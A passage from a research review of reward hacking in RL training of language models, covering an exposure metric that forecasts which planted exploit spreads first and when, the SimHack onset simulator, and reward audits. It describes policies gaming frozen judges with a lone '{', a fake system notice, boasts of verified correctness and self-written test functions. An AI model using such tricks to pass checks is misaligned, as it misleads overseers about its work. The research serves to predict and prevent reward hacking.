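Next, they sampled each fine-tuned policy 4,000 times per set of problems to measure propensities. They then tested every pattern on the judges with 471 other problems. The sampling uses about 5 per cent as many responses as one training run. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 samples, its exposure is at most 0.19, at 95 per cent confidence.

The 36 main runs used GRPO, seven frozen judges with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, and no KL penalty. Four of the judges scored 24 runs, with three seeds each on easy and hard problems. The other three judges scored nine runs on hard problems, to test whether the forecast works for judges that weren't used to develop it. Three control runs had no planted exploits.

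### Which exploit came first

An exploit took hold in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the first to do so was the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the product of propensity and acceptance rate. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs it had neither, so neither measure alone would have predicted it.

The 12 runs share three starting policies, so they are not independent tests. Lyu and colleagues later trained six more policies from fresh starting points. When each starting policy is counted once, the highest exposure correctly predicted the first exploit for all nine, the highest acceptance rate for two and the highest propensity for four.

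A judge's overall accuracy did not help predict exploitation. An earlier study had found that a policy exploited a verifier fine-tuned from a small DeepSeek model, but not the less accurate original model. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both. The fine-tuned verifier graded ordinary answers more accurately (97.9 per cent against 93.3), yet policies exploited it with all three seeds and the original model with only one. The fine-tuned verifier accepts a lone "{" on 63 per cent of problems, and the original on 13 per cent. Few ordinary answers are just a bracket, so this error hardly affects accuracy.

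Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. Across the 12 runs, the onset step t followed

ln t = 5.64 − 1.03 · ln(exposure),

which is close to 280 divided by the exposure. For an exposure of 6.2, the predicted onset is step 43, with a 90 per cent range of about 23 to 80. An inverse relation makes sense if an exploit needs a roughly fixed number of rewarded responses to take hold. The patterns had collected between 234 and 804 by their onset, so the number is only roughly fixed.

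In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps. If Lyu and colleagues' formula held at the unplanted policy's exposure of 0.03, onset would take about 10,000 steps. Nobody has tested the formula at exposures that low, and its constant depends on the training recipe. In Prime Intellect's story-writing runs, "copper" started with about 0.4 rewarded responses per step and reached half of all stories in 45 steps. The formula would give about 730 steps, even to reach its lower threshold for onset. Prime Intellect's learning rate was a hundred times higher, which may explain much of the difference.

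### Why exploits took hold only on hard problems

Problems counted as hard if the original policy had solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it had solved them five to seven times. Of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty, 7 had an exploit only in the run on hard problems, and no pair had an exploit only in the run on easy problems. Patterns with exposures up to 9.4 did not spread on easy problems.

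GRPO's comparison within groups explains much of this. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight responses, an accepted response has the advantage

√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) ).

Early in training, the judges that policies exploited accepted about 21 per cent of responses to hard problems and 64 per cent of responses to easy ones. A rewarded response therefore had an advantage of 1.8 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones, so each reward counted about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem.

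The ratio of 2.6 understates the difference because the judge sometimes rejects the exploit, which trains the policy to avoid it. For a pattern with acceptance rate a, the average advantage is proportional to (a − q)/√(q(1 − q)).

| Acceptance rate of the exploit | Average advantage on hard problems (q = 21%) | Average advantage on easy problems (q = 64%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.22 | −0.71 |
| 61% | 0.98 | −0.06 |
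| 90% | 1.69 | 0.54 |

On easy problems, an exploit that the judge accepts 61 per cent of the time does slightly worse than an ordinary answer, so training discourages it however often the policy writes it. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied propensity by the exploit's average advantage over an ordinary answer, the product separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, mainly because it ranked the patterns on easy problems lower. The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap between them.

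Easy tasks don't always protect against exploits. In Prime Intellect's experiments, a policy earned one reward for following writing instructions and a hidden one for using the word "silver". The table shows how long it took for the word to appear in half of all responses.

| Reward for following the instructions | Steps until half of responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|
| Only if the response passes every check | 38 |
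| One very easy check | 47 |
| If the response passes any one check | 51 |
| Average over all checks | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | 77 |

The word "silver" spread fastest when the task was almost impossible, but it also spread quickly when the task was trivial. The reward for including the word was added to the reward for following the instructions, so a response that followed the instructions could still gain by including it. Lyu and colleagues' judges gave a single pass or fail, so on a problem the policy can already solve, an exploit earns no more than a correct answer. Whether easy tasks encourage exploitation therefore depends on whether an exploit can increase the reward for a response that already completes the task.

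### Blocking one exploit

Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the runs on hard problems with a rule that rejected one pattern, to simulate patching the judge. In two runs they blocked the pattern with the highest acceptance rate, and the first exploit was the same as before. In the other two they blocked the original first exploit, and another replaced it, appearing only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had. Patching the leading exploit gains little time when several have similar exposures.

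The forecast was right in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the fake system notice had the highest remaining exposure, and the judge accepted it 30 per cent of the time. But the judge accepted 26 per cent of the policy's responses overall, so the notice had almost no advantage over an ordinary response and did not spread. The first exploit was instead the pattern with the third-highest exposure. The forecast failed because exposure counts a pattern's rewards without comparing them with what other responses earn.

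### Two patterns, two seeds

In the last six runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns at a time, in 3 to 3.8 per cent of the fine-tuning data. They chose each pair so that exposure would give a different prediction from either acceptance rate or propensity. The patterns were a boast that "advanced algorithms" had found the answer correct, a claim that known theorems prove it, the lone bracket, the opener "Thought process:" and the fake system notice. They ran each pair with one judge and two seeds.

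| Planted patterns | Seed | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Exposure | First exploit (step) | Later exploit (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boast / theorem claim | 0 | 2.1% / 0.6% | 61% / 90% | 3.33 / 1.35 | Boast (60) | None |
| Boast / theorem claim | 1 | 2.2% / 0.4% | 61% / 90% | 3.37 / 0.89 | Boast (50) | Theorem claim (70) |
| Bracket / opener | 0 | 2.5% / 0.7% | 69% / 86% | 4.33 / 1.46 | Bracket (40) | Opener (50) |
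| Bracket / opener | 1 | 2.6% / 0.6% | 69% / 86% | 4.55 / 1.24 | Bracket (40) | Opener (170) |
| Theorem claim / system notice | 0 | 1.4% / 1.9% | 90% / 30% | 3.23 / 1.43 | Theorem claim (60) | None |
| Theorem claim / system notice | 1 | 1.6% / 2.0% | 90% / 30% | 3.66 / 1.55 | Theorem claim (50) | None |

In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure appeared first. Every onset fell within the predicted range, but before its centre.

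The two-pattern runs are also better evidence about the role of chance than the main runs. When two seeds led to different first exploits in the main runs, the doses had also changed, so the difference could be entirely predictable. In the two-pattern runs, the doses stayed the same within each pair, and both seeds gave the same first exploit even though the seed changed the fine-tuning examples, their order and the policy's sampling. With two seeds per pair and a clear gap in exposure, this agreement shows that a large gap usually decides the order, but it doesn't show what happens when two exploits start with nearly equal exposure.

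The runs were less regular after the first exploit. In three of the six, the other pattern took over by step 300, in one case 130 steps after the first onset. This happened because each response is compared with the average of its group. At the start, the judge in the bracket runs accepted about 21 per cent of all responses, so both planted patterns had a large advantage, and the bracket spread first because the policy wrote it about four times as often. Once nearly every response uses the bracket, the group's average acceptance is about 69 per cent. Another bracket response then has no advantage on average, but the opener, accepted 86 per cent of the time, still does. Across all their experiments, Lyu and colleagues found six runs with a later exploit, and in each the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the earlier one.

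A takeover also requires the policy to keep sampling the higher-reward pattern. The two seeds ended with different exploits for only one pair, the boast and the theorem claim. Seed 1 ended with the theorem claim, while in seed 0 the policy stopped producing the claim and the boast remained. The starting rates don't explain this, since the claim was more common at the start of seed 0. This is only one case, but it fits the feedback loop described earlier.

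### Simulating the onset

*SimHack* instead takes one known loophole in a coding task and predicts when the policy will use it in half of its responses, under training recipes that nobody has run yet. In the main experiments, the policy could pass by writing its own test function, which the environment then used to check the solution.

The simulator contains no language model. For each problem it stores the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else, as measured on the starting policy. At each simulated step it draws responses from these probabilities, computes their advantages as GRPO would, and updates the probabilities for every problem. If Δ is the amount by which training has shifted the log-odds of a correct solution or a hack, the update is, apart from a smoothing term,

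Δ(t + 1) = Δ(t) + η · ( A·Δ(t) + b ),

where η follows the learning rate, and A and b depend on the responses just drawn. The simulator learns from real runs how strongly a rewarded hack on one problem raises hacking on the others.

*SimHack* fitted these effects to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, then forecast onset for eight recipes on a 4-billion-parameter policy, simulating each recipe 100 times. The predicted median onsets were off by 11.3 per cent on average, and the predicted order of the recipes had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real one. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict five others was less accurate, with an average error of 23.5 per cent and a rank correlation of 0.67. Onset therefore varies so much between seeds that the median of five runs is a poor guide.

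The average makes both methods look slightly more accurate than they are, because both errors are exactly zero for the recipe with the lowest learning rate. This is probably because hacking never reached half of the responses, and *SimHack* treats hacking in such runs as starting at their last step. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9 per cent. The simulator was also hardly better than five real runs at predicting the step by which a fifth of runs have started hacking, which matters most when choosing a safe length for a run.

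Hacking began at an earlier step when there were more responses per problem. *SimHack* suggests that larger samples find rare hacks sooner. Normalisation probably adds to this effect. If a hack is the only rewarded response in a group of G, its advantage is (G − 1)/√G, which is 3.75 for a group of 16 and 7.9 for a group of 64. Such groups are about four times as common at the larger size, but each response has a quarter of the weight. These two changes roughly cancel, so the average push towards a rare hack about doubles. A larger group also uses more responses per step, so hacking can begin at an earlier step without beginning after fewer responses.

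The order of the problems also affected the onset. Training on easy problems first led to an earlier onset than many other orders, perhaps because it left the hard problems grouped late in the run, when there were few correct solutions to compete with the hacks. Four orders designed with the simulator's help delayed the real onset by an average of 96.6 per cent compared with four simpler orders. The simpler orders included easy-first and hack-prone-first, so the improvement over a random order may be smaller.

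A higher starting rate of hacking did not always lead to an earlier onset in these experiments. This doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues, who predicted the order of exploits within a single run, where the recipe is the same for every exploit. *SimHack* needs reference runs on the same problems with the same loophole. Ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger policy, so the simulator saves compute for anyone comparing more than a few recipes.

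### The same exploit on different problems

Exposure is the product of two averages, so it can mislead if both vary between problems. Suppose a policy writes a pattern in 4 per cent of responses and the judge accepts it on half of the problems, which gives an exposure of 5.1 rewarded responses per step. The actual number is 10.2 if the policy writes the pattern only on problems where the judge accepts it, and zero if it writes the pattern only on the others. The product is probably accurate for a lone bracket, which has nothing to do with the question, but it may not be for a plausible wrong answer.

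Li and colleagues found that in their small multiplication network, this overlap determined which way training pushed a wrong answer and affected which patch worked best. The policy's final accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points between two patches that removed the same number of the checker's errors. Li and colleagues recommend first fixing the mistakes that a model repeats across problems, even if other errors are just as numerous.

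This may help explain a failed attempt to produce reward hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed checker. The group trained Qwen3 policies, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and varied the hyperparameters, the mixture of exploits and the number of attempts per problem. The policies learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. In an example run, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers grew five times more slowly than the reward, and part of that gap came from honest solutions with bugs.

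EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models don't carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another. This would matter in its task because a typical exploit worked on only about 4 per cent of the problems. In *SimHack*'s main environment, one exploit worked on every problem, and Qwen3 policies learned it readily. A policy could still hack many of EleutherAI's problems if it learned to look for flaws in general. After fine-tuning on examples of 13 exploit types, a 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model used new types without being asked in about 25 per cent of cases, while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did so in under 5 per cent. But GPT-OSS policies did not learn to hack in Golechha and colleagues' RL runs, so a model that uses new exploits after fine-tuning won't necessarily hack under RL.

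Other results show that a loophole does not always lead to exploitation. Gupta and Joshi report that only 2 of 8 models learned to cheat on Countdown-Code through RL alone. They also describe an experiment without planted exploits in which 5 of 10 seeds collapsed against the same judge, mostly to empty outputs. A forecast for such a case would have to be a probability.

There is less evidence on coding tasks with several built-in loopholes. Lyu and colleagues report that in the CATCH testbed (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a model's initial propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning reward both affected when hacking emerged. The same two conditions mattered in the maths experiments.

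### Measuring very rare exploits

Lyu and colleagues could measure propensities with 4,000 samples because they had planted the exploits. Measuring an exploit that appears once in a million responses requires another method. EleutherAI tried importance sampling. They began the model's reasoning with a few words that tend to lead to an exploit, measured how often one followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words on its own.

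The estimates were poor when exploits were rare. At the first checkpoint, direct sampling gave a rate of about 3 in 10,000, and importance sampling gave 3 in a billion. The method assumed that a model first reasons about cheating and then cheats, but most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploiting code. But the trend in the estimates over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the exploit types that later became common from those that didn't. This was an easy test, since most of the negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data, and all the models learned by fine-tuning on examples instead of RL.

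### Auditing only the reward

A simpler approach would test the reward before training, without the policy. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues tried this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), on a task with an exact gold reward. A 4-billion-parameter policy explained why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request, and the researchers could compute exactly which facts had determined the decision. They built flawed versions of the reward and measured how often each scored the worse of two explanations higher, and whether it tended to overrate or underrate explanations.

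One flawed reward checked only whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision, so citing every fact earned full marks. It scored the worse explanation higher 21 per cent of the time and tended to score explanations too high. Policies trained on it padded their explanations with irrelevant facts, and in one run true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while training on the exact reward raised it to an average of 0.871. Rewards with random errors also lowered quality but did not lead to padding. Rewards that ranked explanations almost correctly did little harm. A reward that checked only the decision gave every response full marks, so 137 of 150 steps provided no training signal. Arunkumar and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from a short trial run.

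The audit distinguished these outcomes but did not predict their size. In the original runs, the loss of quality was proportional to the rate of wrong preferences times the share of steps that provided a signal. When the researchers repeated the work with different software and hardware, the constants were about three to four times smaller, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the change. The loss also depended on the starting policy, which an audit of the reward alone can't capture. The padding reward lowered quality by only 0.017 when training started from a weak version of Phi-3.5-mini, but by 0.087 when it started from a better one.

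### From training steps to KL distance

Lyu and colleagues trained one small policy for 300 steps and used detectors for known patterns, so their forecast would miss an exploit that nobody had listed. They also don't report KL distances. *SimHack*'s dataset includes runs with λ = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, but the paper doesn't break down its results by λ or by KL distance. No one has yet tested either forecast across a KL sweep.

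Some KL distances can be estimated from the propensities. The fine-tuned policy wrote the lone bracket 2.5 per cent of the time, so a policy that always writes it is about 3.7 nats away. A policy that always writes the opener is about 5.0 nats away. The original model's combined rate for all 14 patterns was about one in 9,000, so either policy would be more than 9 nats from it. Planting an exploit therefore removes much of the distance a sweep would otherwise have to cover.

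Penalised runs might not reproduce these takeovers. In the bracket runs, an accepted bracket earns the same reward as a correct answer, so the exact optimum keeps the two in their starting proportions. The original policy solved the hard problems in roughly a fifth of its attempts, so the bracket would make up only about a tenth of accepted responses. In the unpenalised runs, the bracket took over first and then the opener, which must be an effect of the training path. Training the same starting policies to convergence at several values of λ, with a correct penalty gradient, would show whether exposure still predicts the first exploit when the run approaches its optimum.
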